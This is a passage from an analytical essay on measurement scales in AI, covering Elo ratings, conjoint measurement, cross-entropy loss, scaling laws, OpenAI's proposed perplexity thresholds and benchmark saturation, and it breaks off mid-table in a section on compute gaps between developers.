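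The study also fits a power law to the Elo ratings themselves and gets an exponent of 0.05 for each game. This treats Elo as a ratio scale, which it isn't. A program that improves from 2,000 to 2,242 gains 12 per cent, but if every rating were 1,000 points lower, the same improvement would be 24 per cent. Thompson and colleagues compare their small exponents with estimates of 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of physical capital on national output, and conclude that an extra unit of ordinary capital brings far more benefit. If output is measured as strength instead, the exponents for chess and Go are higher than those for capital.

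Neumann and Gros obtained cleaner data by training their own players with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. Their 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago, another board game, varied in network size and compute. Among the best agents at each level of compute, strength rose as the 0.55 power of compute in both games, which corresponds to 220 Elo points per tenfold increase. From another researcher's similar experiment on small boards of the game Hex, they calculated an exponent of about 1.3, or 520 points. Both results are straight lines when Elo is plotted against the logarithm of compute. But ten times the compute multiplied strength by about 3.5 in Connect Four and Pentago and by about 20 in Hex, so returns in strength diminished in the first two games and increased in the third.

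Neumann and Gros say that researchers sometimes overlooked power laws in game-playing systems because a power law appears as a logarithmic curve in Elo. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports at least partial power laws between strength and network size in two more games, Oware and Checkers. In Connect Four, the trend stopped when agents came within 10 Elo points of a perfect player. Changing the scale can't remove that plateau, because players with the same results against every opponent get the same rating on any scale.

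The weather forecasts in the study by Thompson and colleagues differ in that their errors are measured in units with an independent meaning. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a fall of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the average error of three-day temperature forecasts. Zero error means a perfect forecast, and converting to Celsius only multiplies the errors by a constant. Whether the curve is logarithmic therefore depends on the forecasts, not on the choice of scale, though the data hardly settle it. The logarithmic fit explains 94 per cent of the variation in the error, and the power-law fit explains 92 per cent of the variation in its logarithm, but these figures aren't strictly comparable. The logarithmic curve must eventually fail, because the average error was 3.0 degrees in 2017 and about nine more tenfold increases would bring it to zero, below which it can't fall.

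### What survives a change of scale

The same problem affects descriptions of progress over time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) notes that papers describe progress in computer chess as linear because ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but could equally describe it as exponential because strength is an exponential function of rating. He argues that overall measures of AI progress have the same weakness, and that even a complete ranking of AI systems by intelligence would leave it very unclear what numbers to assign them.

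Ord's main subject is a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He models it by making the growth rate of a capability A depend on A's current level. If A grows in proportion to its own size, it grows exponentially, while its logarithm grows at a constant rate. Researchers watching the same systems would therefore report an explosion if they measured A, but steady progress if they measured its logarithm.

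Whether progress is faster than exponential also depends on the measure chosen. If A grows at the rate A · log(A), it becomes an exponential of an exponential, which outgrows any exponential, but log(A) grows only exponentially.

Whether growth becomes infinite within a finite time does stay the same across a large class of measures. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at the rate A². Its value at time t is 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. The logarithm of A goes to infinity at the same moment, because a logarithm grows without limit when its argument does. Ord calls two measures "similar" if unlimited growth in either implies unlimited growth in the other, so if one of them becomes infinite at a finite time, the other does too, at the same time.

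A measure with a ceiling behaves differently from one without. In the same example, A/(1 + A) equals 1/(2 − t), which reaches its maximum of 1 when A becomes infinite. Ord illustrates this with the average time a system works before making a mistake, which could become infinite just because the system had reached 100 per cent reliability on one kind of task. He makes a similar point about time horizons. He borrows a distinction from physics, where some infinities come only from the choice of coordinates. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that a change of coordinates removes it.

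This result helps little with a claim of logarithmic returns. If compute could grow without limit, similar measures would agree on whether capability would too, which would distinguish a logarithmic curve from an S-curve but not from a linear one. Ord also suspects that real growth will hit limits before it becomes infinite, partly because each round of building a better system takes some minimum time. The scaling claim concerns finite budgets, and over any finite range the shape of the curve still depends on the measure.

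### Choosing a natural scale

Someone defending the claim could reply that some scales are more natural than others, and that perhaps returns are logarithmic on the natural one. For example, nobody would measure chess engines by the cube of their Elo rating, even though it would rank them correctly.

Chess shows why naturalness may not be enough to choose a scale. Players find Elo natural because it turns a long record of results into differences they can compare. Ord calls Bradley-Terry strength the more fundamental measure because it gives the odds directly. Both are simple and useful, but they lead to different conclusions about returns.

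Fogelson and colleagues suggest choosing the metric that reflects how much each improvement is worth to the system's users. That can determine a scale for one purpose, but different users may need different scales. A tournament player may care about the chance of beating a particular opponent, which cannot exceed 100%, while an engine developer may care about the engine's rating, which has no upper limit in practice.

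The same choice arises in a recent proposal for AI evaluation, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which grades tasks by the share of the world's population that could do them, estimated from human test results with the help of a language model. On a logarithmic scale with base 10, a task that one person in a hundred can do is at level 2, and a task that one in ten thousand can do is at level 4. The paper describes the levels as a ratio scale in Stevens's sense. Level 0 has a natural meaning, that everyone succeeds, and changing the base only multiplies the levels by a constant. But the rarity of success is also on a ratio scale, where the second task scores 100 times as high as the first, not twice as high. If each tenfold increase in compute raised a model by one level, its level would grow logarithmically with compute,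 while the rarity score of the tasks it could do would grow in proportion to compute.

### Earning equal intervals

Scientists have sometimes started with only an order and later found equal intervals. The Mohs scale is ordinal because it ranks minerals by which can scratch which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, later methods of testing hardness allow ratio scales. An ordinal scale may thus reflect the tests researchers have developed so far, and someone could yet find equal intervals for intelligence.

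For length, the extra structure comes from addition, because two rods laid end to end have the combined length of both. Nobody can combine two intelligences this way, but the theory of conjoint measurement shows that doing so isn't always necessary. The economist Gérard Debreu and then the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out the theory independently in the early 1960s. If two factors jointly determine an outcome, researchers can use the trade-offs between them to find equal intervals, even when they know only the order of the outcomes.

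For AI, the factors could be the ability of a model and the difficulty of a task. The success rates below are invented.

| | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Model 2 | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| Model 3 | 85% | 75% | ? |

Model 1 does as well on easy tasks as Model 2 does on medium ones, so the improvement from Model 1 to Model 2 offsets the move from easy to medium tasks. Model 2 on easy tasks and Model 3 on medium tasks both score 75 per cent, so the improvement from Model 2 to Model 3 offsets the same move. If ability and difficulty combine by addition and subtraction, these two improvements are equal. The reasoning uses only ties between success rates, so relabelling the percentages in any way that kept their order would not change the conclusion.

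The missing entry, Model 3's score on hard tasks, can be used to test whether an additive scale fits the table. Model 1 on medium tasks ties with Model 2 on hard ones, so the step from Model 1 to Model 2 also offsets the move from medium to hard. The step from Model 2 to Model 3 is the same size, so Model 3 must score 60 per cent on hard tasks, as Model 2 does on medium ones. If it scored 50 per cent, no additive scale could fit. A convincing case would require many such checks across models and tasks, whereas item response theory, the usual method for estimating ability from test results, typically assumes this kind of structure from the start.

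If the checks succeeded, a developer could test a claim of logarithmic returns in ability by seeing whether each tenfold increase in compute offset the same increase in difficulty. But researchers could also replace the ability and difficulty scores with their exponentials, divide instead of subtracting, and fit the table equally well. Elo ratings and Bradley-Terry strengths are related in this way. Conjoint measurement therefore determines an interval scale only once researchers agree to represent equal trade-offs by equal differences rather than equal ratios.

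### Temperature and the simplicity of laws

Temperature is the usual example of a scale that scientists chose because it made the laws of nature simple. Stevens says that people marked off equal intervals of temperature by equal volumes of expansion. Under that rule, thermometers containing different liquids can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but differ in between, because the liquids expand unevenly. Physicists settled on absolute temperature, which is proportional to the pressure of a thin gas at constant volume. They could have used the logarithm or square of absolute temperature and still made correct predictions, but with more complicated equations.

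This precedent partly supports the defenders of a logarithmic scale. Romero and colleagues also cite temperature, and argue that researchers could in principle construct scales for cognitive capabilities similarly. If one measure of capability made many regularities simple, that would be a good reason to prefer it.

There is a strong case for absolute temperature because it simplifies several largely unrelated laws, such as those for gas pressure and heat-engine efficiency. If a developer picks a score because it makes returns to compute logarithmic, the score simplifies only one law, and that law holds because of how the score was chosen. To avoid this circularity, the score would also have to simplify something else, such as the relation between a model's success and a task's difficulty.

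### Whether intelligence is a quantity

All these remedies assume that there is some quantity to find. The psychologist Joel Michell doubted that psychologists had established this for the attributes they claim to measure. On the traditional view he defends, an attribute is a quantity only if its levels have an additive structure, as lengths do. Whether intelligence has this structure is an empirical question, and getting numbers from a test does not settle it. People could be perfectly ranked by intelligence without there being any fact about whether one difference is twice another. Michell (1997) insisted that psychologists should give this criticism a principled answer, and that the doubts would remain until they did.

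One reply is Stevens's definition of measurement as the assignment of numbers by a rule. Under that definition, intelligence tests are measurements, and the remaining question is what type of scale they produce. Stevens also denied that measurement requires physical addition, since someone with three suitable balances could make a set of standard weights without putting two in the same pan. This shows that researchers can find additive structure indirectly, but it gives no reason to think that intelligence has such structure, and Stevens was willing to call intelligence scales ordinal.

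Other replies accept more of Michell's demand. Conjoint measurement specifies results that would reveal a psychological quantity, which answers the charge that such quantities are impossible in principle. A comment from advocates of Rasch measurement, a school of test design that builds tests to fit an additive model, treats such models as ideals. *Scientific Measurement* compares them to Galileo's frictionless vacuum, which no experiment fully achieves but which still made physics possible. The comparison is reasonable if the departures from the ideal are small and have known causes, as friction does. It is less convincing if designers get a good fit by discarding tasks that don't conform, because an AI model's performance on those tasks may be part of its intelligence too.

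Michell (2020) later extended his criticism to the representational theory of measurement, which underlies much of this work. In that theory, numbers represent observable relations. In his proposal for AI, Perrier uses the example of one system being "at least as capable as" another, and notes that the properties of the relation determine whether a meaningful scale exists. A consistent ranking of every pair of systems would justify an ordinal scale, but a claim about equal gains needs evidence of more than consistent ranking.

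Developers can avoid Michell's objection by making claims about performance instead of intelligence. Odds of winning, forecast errors and dollars earned are quantities whether or not intelligence is one. Anyone with two engines and enough time can test the claim that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of winning by four. That relationship is a power law in strength and a logarithmic curve in Elo, and the claim gives no reason to call either one the shape of returns to intelligence.

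## Prediction loss as the metric

Prediction loss, which the classic scaling laws describe, is an obvious candidate for the metric missing from Altman's formula. Researchers can measure it precisely and have tracked it over many orders of magnitude of compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a possible shared benchmark for general intelligence.

### Loss and perplexity

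At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, researchers take the probability it gave to the token that did come next, compute the negative logarithm and average the results over the whole text:

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token after seeing all the earlier ones. L, the cross-entropy loss, is zero if the model gives probability 1 to every token that occurs. It has no upper limit, because the loss on a token grows without bound as the token's probability approaches zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

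*Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* gives an example in which a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three words. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61. Their average, the loss, is 1.17, and the perplexity is 3.2, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely words. If the model had given each word a probability of 0.6, the loss would have been 0.51 and the perplexity 1.7.

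Loss is better justified as a measurement scale than most scores in AI. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with logarithms to base 2. One nat is 1.44 bits, so changing the unit multiplies every loss by the same constant. That makes loss a ratio scale in Stevens's classification. *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) points out that researchers can also calculate loss for any model that predicts the next token, whatever its internal design.

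However, loss measures error in predicting text. According to the same article, perplexity tracks performance on practical tasks in some settings but not in others. Loss and perplexity also space models differently. Models with losses of 3, 2 and 1 are equally spaced in loss, but their perplexities are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so in perplexity the first improvement is almost three times as large as the second.

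### The scaling laws

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many models of different sizes and fitted three formulas to the losses:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α_N, with α_N ≈ 0.076

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α_D, with α_D ≈ 0.095

L(C) = (C_c / C)^α_C, with α_C ≈ 0.050

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and token positions. D is the number of tokens in the training data, and C is the training compute when the developer splits it optimally between model size and training length. N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants that set the level of each curve. They depend on how the researchers split text into tokens, so they have no deeper meaning. Each formula applies when the other resources don't limit the model's performance.

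All three are power laws. With a compute exponent of 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89.

| Compute | Loss | Fall from the previous row | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | | 2.72 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 2.44 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 2.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 2.03 |

If returns were logarithmic, each tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by the same amount, 0.11 from a starting loss of 1. Under Kaplan's power law the reductions shrink, but so slowly that the difference matters mainly over a long range. After ten tenfold increases, the power law gives a loss of 0.32, while the logarithmic line would have fallen below zero, which is impossible. Halving the loss under Kaplan's law takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

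Kaplan's formulas would let the loss approach zero, but Kaplan and colleagues recognised that it has to level off before then, because text is partly unpredictable. After the words "my favourite colour is", even a perfect predictor can only spread its probability over several colours. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put this floor into the equation in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), based on more than 400 training runs:

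L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Chinchilla, which the same team built to test the law, used a similar amount of compute but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94.

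A law for compute follows from this one. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. For a fixed C, the best split between size and data is the one at which shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, and there αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The two terms therefore stay in a fixed proportion as the budget grows, and both fall with the same power of compute:

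L = E + K / C^0.154

K is a constant, and the exponent is αβ/(α + β). Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess over the floor by 0.70. A model with a loss of 1.94 would fall to 1.87, then 1.81, then 1.78. The steps shrink faster than under Kaplan's law because more compute reduces only the excess.

The floor is less certain than the rest of the curve because nobody has trained a model that reaches it. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of Hoffmann's data from a published chart, fitted the same equation and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. Their fit puts Chinchilla about 0.16 above the floor, compared with 0.25 in the original.

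Both laws give logarithmic returns in the *logarithm* of the loss, or of its excess over the floor, but not in the loss itself. Under Kaplan's law, a score defined as 20 · log₁₀(1/L) gains exactly one point for every tenfold increase in compute. If that score measured intelligence, Altman's formula would be exactly correct. But choosing the score for that reason would be the circular choice of scale already described.

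### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki made his case in "Perplexity and Intelligence", a post OpenAI published with figures that AI companies usually keep secret. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates the post to 22 November 2026.

In Pachocki's simplified account, a developer builds a large computer, trains a model on it to predict a huge body of text, and then uses other techniques to draw out abilities the model has already acquired. The training on text is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. Later stages, often grouped as post-training, include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. Pachocki holds that surprising new capabilities come mainly from pretraining, and that perplexity is the best measure of its progress.

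Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set behind these figures as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company holds out of training. The perplexities below assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
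| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model he does not name | about 0.76 | 2.14 | New results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further "transformative" capabilities, of unknown kind |

These losses are far below Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 because code is repetitive and easier to predict than general text. That floor applies only to one collection of text, split into tokens in one way.

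The table leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, although Pachocki credits GPT-2 with writing coherent paragraphs and GPT-3 with learning a task from a few examples in its prompt. He explains in a footnote that the ability to predict code is a poor measure of those two models' general capabilities because of what they were trained on. He chose code anyway because OpenAI relies most on its code-prediction numbers.

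Perplexity is better than benchmarks for tracking progress over many years. A test that suited GPT-2 was useless by the time of GPT-4, and most modern tests would have been too hard for GPT-2 to be useful. Loss on a fixed text can distinguish models as long as their loss stays well above the lowest achievable value. It also works the same way whether people or AI systems design the next model, which matters to Pachocki because he thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

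The evidence that loss drives intelligence is weaker. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and its post reports that groundbreaking results began once the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. But this is one company's experience, and its models were improving in other ways at the same time. A better base model, better reinforcement learning and more inference compute could each have contributed, and the loss figure can't separate their effects. Pachocki also stresses that nobody could have known in advance which capabilities would appear at which loss. He likewise extrapolates that something new will arrive at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, without predicting what it will be.

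He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One example he gives is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. As PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes, he named neither a first limit nor a date.

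A limit of this kind works with a much weaker scale than a claim about returns needs. To enforce a limit of 0.70, developers only need to agree on which models are above it and which are below, so an ordinal scale is enough. Perplexity could therefore work as a regulatory threshold even if it were useless for measuring how much more intelligent one model is than another.

Pachocki lists four limitations himself:

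- Developers test on different text and train on different mixtures of data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Its importance lies in the new capabilities that he expects to follow from improvements in it.
- It ignores advances outside pretraining. Reasoning at length before answering makes models far more capable but does not lower their perplexity.
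- Nobody knows the floor. Loss can't reach zero on real data, and OpenAI has not established how much of the remaining loss is irreducible.

The third limitation is a serious problem for applying this metric to Altman's formula, which includes inference compute. Using extra inference compute for longer reasoning doesn't change the base model's loss, so the returns to that compute are zero on this metric.

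### Smaller gains and larger leaps

Pachocki also predicts, under the fourth limitation, that progress on perplexity will appear to slow near the floor, but that "smaller gains on perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in model intelligence". If perplexity measured intelligence, a smaller gain in perplexity would be a smaller leap in intelligence. The prediction therefore needs a second scale, on which the distances between models differ from their distances in loss, and OpenAI's post does not define one.

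A large improvement on rare, difficult tokens may barely change the average loss. Most tokens in a computer program are routine, and models learn to predict those early. Suppose that predicting one token in every 1,000 requires understanding a difficult bug, and that a better model raises the probability of the right token from 1 per cent to 90 per cent. The average loss falls by ln(90)/1,000, or about 0.0045, which would hardly show on a chart. As models master the routine tokens, difficult tokens like this one may account for more of the loss that can still be removed.

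But a model could get the same 0.0045 without understanding the bug, by making 47 routine tokens in every 1,000 about 10 per cent more probable, perhaps by learning the company's formatting habits. The average over all tokens is the same in both cases, so to support his prediction with loss data, Pachocki would need to show where in the text the late gains occur.

A second scale could count how many times a model has halved its excess loss over the floor. The table applies this scale to the figures in the post, taking 0.69 as the middle of the expected window. The three floors are invented because the real one is unknown.

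| Step in loss | Fall in loss | Halvings if the floor is 0 | Halvings if the floor is 0.50 | Halvings if the floor is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 0.91 to 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| 0.76 to 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 1.46 |

Measured in loss, the step into the window is about half the size of the step before it. Measured in halvings, it is also smaller if the floor is 0 or 0.50, but larger if the floor is 0.65. Whether the forecast of a larger leap from a smaller gain is right in halvings therefore depends on the floor, which nobody has measured.

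The floor also determines what the step would cost. If the excess falls as in the compute law derived from Hoffmann's equation, each halving takes about 90 times the compute. With no better algorithms, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would then take less than twice the compute if the floor is 0, about 8 times if it is 0.50, and about 700 times if it is 0.65. (Hoffmann's exponents come from other text and older models, so these figures are only rough illustrations.)

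Pachocki's remark also has a weaker and a stronger reading, and the wording of the post fits both. On the weaker reading, a fall of 0.01 in loss counts for more near the floor than far above it. The halving scale has that property wherever the floor is, and every tenfold increase in compute adds half a halving on that scale, so returns are logarithmic, as Altman said. On the stronger reading, each tenfold increase in compute brings a bigger leap in intelligence than the last, even though the loss falls by less. Returns in intelligence would then be better than logarithmic, and Altman's formula would be wrong.

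### Comparing one developer with another

Microsoft quickly took up the proposal. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test set, which Microsoft used with permission. He described it as roughly comparable to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. MAI-2 Base is apparently the model that the Brazilian magazine Exame had described a month earlier in *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active for any one input, and Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia processors for 38 days.

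Microsoft had not finished the model's post-training when Exame wrote about it. A base model that matches another on loss can still end up much better or worse at practical work, depending on what its developer does next. So the figure of 0.819 is evidence that the two companies' pretraining is at a similar level, at least for predicting OpenAI's code, but not of how their finished products compare.

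Even this limited comparison depended on unusual conditions. Microsoft had access to the test set and uses the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) as OpenAI. Most developers have their own tokenisers. Loss is an average per token, so it changes with the number of tokens even when a model's predictions for the whole text stay the same.

Suppose two models each give a 3,000-byte file a total loss of 900 nats. The first model's tokeniser splits the file into 1,000 tokens, so its loss is 0.90 nats per token. The second model's tokeniser splits it into 900 tokens, so its loss is 1.00. The models predict the file equally well, but on OpenAI's scale the difference in their loss per token would be larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

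The usual remedy is to divide by something that doesn't depend on the tokeniser. *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity* (2024) defines one such measure, the average cross-entropy per character, and shows that under some assumptions it can be derived from the probabilities a model gives to tokens. Suleyman suggested bits per byte for future comparisons:

bits per byte = (L / ln 2) · (number of tokens / number of bytes)

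Both models in the example score 0.43. The correction is simple and effective, and developers could adopt it without revealing anything about their models except the loss.

The problem of which text to use remains. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called Paloma because developers commonly report perplexity on a single body of text and assume that the result extends to others. Paloma measures perplexity separately on 546 domains of English and code, including the 100 largest communities on Reddit and various programming languages. A model trained mostly on code could beat a rival on OpenAI's snapshot but lose on medical discussions. Combining the 546 results into one number requires choosing how to weight them, which is the problem Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised.

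If developers share a test set so that they can compare results, the text can end up in their training data. A model that has memorised it will get a low loss even if it is no better at predicting new text. An independent body could hold the text and run the tests, though it would need access to unreleased base models.

According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind raised a different objection, that a low loss does not prove a model is accurate. This follows from the definition of loss, which measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, including their mistakes. A model that correctly predicts a common error in code therefore gets a lower loss than one that predicts the right answer.

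### Flat loss and rising capability

The plot in OpenAI's post shows little change in loss between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over the same period, OpenAI's models learned to reason at length before answering, and their benchmark scores, composite indices and time horizons all rose steeply. Measuring intelligence by base-model loss would imply that it barely changed in those years, and few people who used both models would agree with that.

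This is a large-scale example of Pachocki's third limitation. It also weakens his claim that new capabilities come mainly from better prediction. He could reply that GPT-4 already had the capacity for long reasoning and that later training only drew it out. But if three years of progress can come from drawing out capacity a model already has, a base model's loss is a poor guide to how capable its finished versions will be.

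The plot falls steeply in 2026, starting with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's post attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems automating the work. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of measurement. This could happen in several ways, though nobody has shown that it did.

OpenAI switched to a new tokeniser with GPT-4o in 2024, and it is unclear whether the plot corrects for this. The new tokeniser has a larger vocabulary and tends to need fewer tokens for the same text. If it needed 5 per cent fewer for OpenAI's code, a model whose predictions had not changed would appear to get worse, from 0.91 to 0.96. Some real progress could therefore be hidden by the change of units in the flat stretch after GPT-4. The steep fall in 2026 would need another explanation, unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

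Changes in training data could account for some of that fall. If OpenAI's recent models train on a larger share of code, or on newer code that resembles the snapshot, their loss on this test would drop faster than on other text. OpenAI also says the held-out set is small. Random variation is a minor worry because every model is tested on the same tokens, but loss on a small sample of one company's code may be unusually sensitive to a few coding habits or libraries that later models happened to learn. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing bits per byte for the same models on several kinds of text.

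Evidence from practical work in 2026 doesn't clearly match the steep fall in loss either. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam examined data on how OpenAI uses AI internally, including the length of real research tasks that its systems complete with 80 per cent success. From June to October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than prominent forecasts had projected. Growth slower than forecast can still be fast, and the models in use in those months may not have been the ones with the lowest loss. Even so, loss barely changed while other measures of capability rose, then fell sharply in a year when performance on real research tasks fell short of forecasts.

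## Benchmark scores and saturation

Benchmark scores rose steeply in the years when the loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed, so they measure something that loss does not. They are also easy to interpret, since a score of 60 per cent means the model solved 60 of every 100 tasks. But scores cannot follow a logarithmic curve indefinitely, because a percentage must stay between 0 and 100 and the curve is unbounded.

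If a score follows M = a + b · log₁₀(R), with b in percentage points, it rises from 0 to 100 over 100/b tenfold increases in the resource R, or five in Amodei's illustration. A benchmark percentage can therefore show logarithmic returns over a limited range of R, but not over the "arbitrary amounts of money" in Altman's post.

### Steady gains in ability, uneven gains in score

A score has to flatten as it approaches 0 or 100 per cent. Researchers usually describe this with a logistic curve, which becomes a straight line when the score is converted to log-odds. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in logits. A score of 50 per cent is 0 logits, and each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

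Suppose a model's ability rises by exactly one logit with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute | Ability in logits | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | |
| 10 | −2 | 12% | 7 |
| 100 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 95% | 7 |

The example assumes that returns in logits are logarithmic throughout, but someone who saw only the scores would reach different conclusions at different times. Up to the fourth row, each tenfold increase raises the score by more than the last, so returns seem to be accelerating. From 27 to 73 per cent, they look logarithmic. After that they shrink, and the observer might conclude that scaling had stopped working.

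The mix of questions also shapes the curve. Suppose half the questions are of average difficulty (0 logits) and the other half are 8 logits harder. A model with an ability of 3 scores 48 per cent and a model with an ability of 5 scores 52 per cent, because both answer nearly all of the first half correctly and almost none of the second. The score rises by four points for a hundredfold increase in compute. Fogelson and colleagues warn that benchmark designers seldom choose the spread of difficulty deliberately, so a plateau like this one may be due more to the test than to the models.

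### From the loss on a token to the score on a task

Fogelson and colleagues also derive an S-curve from the scaling laws for loss. They extend an argument made in 2023 by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, and it has four steps:

1. Compute lowers the loss per token as a power law. Leaving out the irreducible part, L = A · C^(−α).
2. A loss of L corresponds to a probability of about e^(−L) that the model gets a token right.
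3. If a correct answer needs T tokens and the errors are independent, the accuracy on the whole task is e^(−L) multiplied by itself T times, or e^(−LT).
4. When LT is small, e^(−LT) is close to 1 − LT, so the error rate ε is roughly LT.

Together, the first three steps give

accuracy = exp(−A · T · C^(−α))

This is a Gompertz curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, an S-curve that climbs quickly at the bottom and flattens slowly at the top. Halving the loss takes about 90 times the compute, using the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann's scaling law. The table starts from a model whose total loss over an answer is 4.

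| Compute | Loss over the whole answer | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% | 98% |
| 90 | 2 | 14% | 86% |
| 8,100 | 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 730,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 39% |
| 66 million | 0.25 | 78% | 22% |
| 5.9 billion | 0.125 | 88% | 12% |
| 530 billion | 0.0625 | 94% | 6% |

Near the top of the curve, each 90-fold increase in compute roughly halves the error rate ε, so the logarithm of 1/ε rises by a fixed amount each time. Fogelson and colleagues call this quantity the error rate's orders of magnitude, or the number of nines of reliability. Accuracy of 90 per cent is one nine, 99 per cent is two and 99.9 per cent is three. They suggest that a scale of this kind, which is linear in the logarithm of compute, may best explain benchmark scores.

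This supports a version of Altman's formula, but with Hoffmann's exponent, one more nine takes about 3 million times the compute. The derivation also makes the idealised assumption that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but defend the assumption because the resulting curves resemble published ones. The derivation covers only gains from a lower loss, so it leaves out any accuracy a model gains by checking its work.

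### Budgets that stop mattering

An S-curve and a logarithmic curve also have different implications for competition, because the gap between a richer and a poorer developer eventually closes on some metrics and persists on others. Fogelson and colleagues call the first kind of metric "meek" and the second "mighty". Their main case compares a frontier developer whose spending grows exponentially with a rival whose spending stays fixed, while both benefit from better hardware and algorithms.

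For a metric P that is a smooth function of compute and never falls as compute rises, "meek" means that

P(bᵗ · C₀) − P(aᵗ · C₀) → 0 as t grows

for every starting level C₀ and every pair of growth factors b > a > 1. The proof that every such metric with an upper limit is meek is short: a quantity that keeps rising but can't pass a limit must settle at some value, both developers' scores settle at the same value, and the difference goes to zero.

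For metrics without an upper limit, the dividing line is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, by a similar calculation. If both budgets start at C₀ = 1, their logarithms are t · log(b) and t · log(a), which keep moving apart. The ratio of these logarithms is fixed, so taking a second logarithm leaves a constant gap of log(log(b)/log(a)). This threshold is very low, since the double logarithm (using natural logarithms) rises only from 3.88 to 4.05 as compute grows from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

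Fogelson and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improvements multiply compute per dollar by 1.36, better algorithms and data multiply effective compute by 2.8, and frontier developers triple their spending. Effective compute then grows 11.4-fold a year at the frontier and 3.8-fold on a fixed budget. The following results apply those rates to the one-logit curve.

| Year | Frontier score | Fixed-budget score | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
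|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | 14% | 15 | 1.0 |
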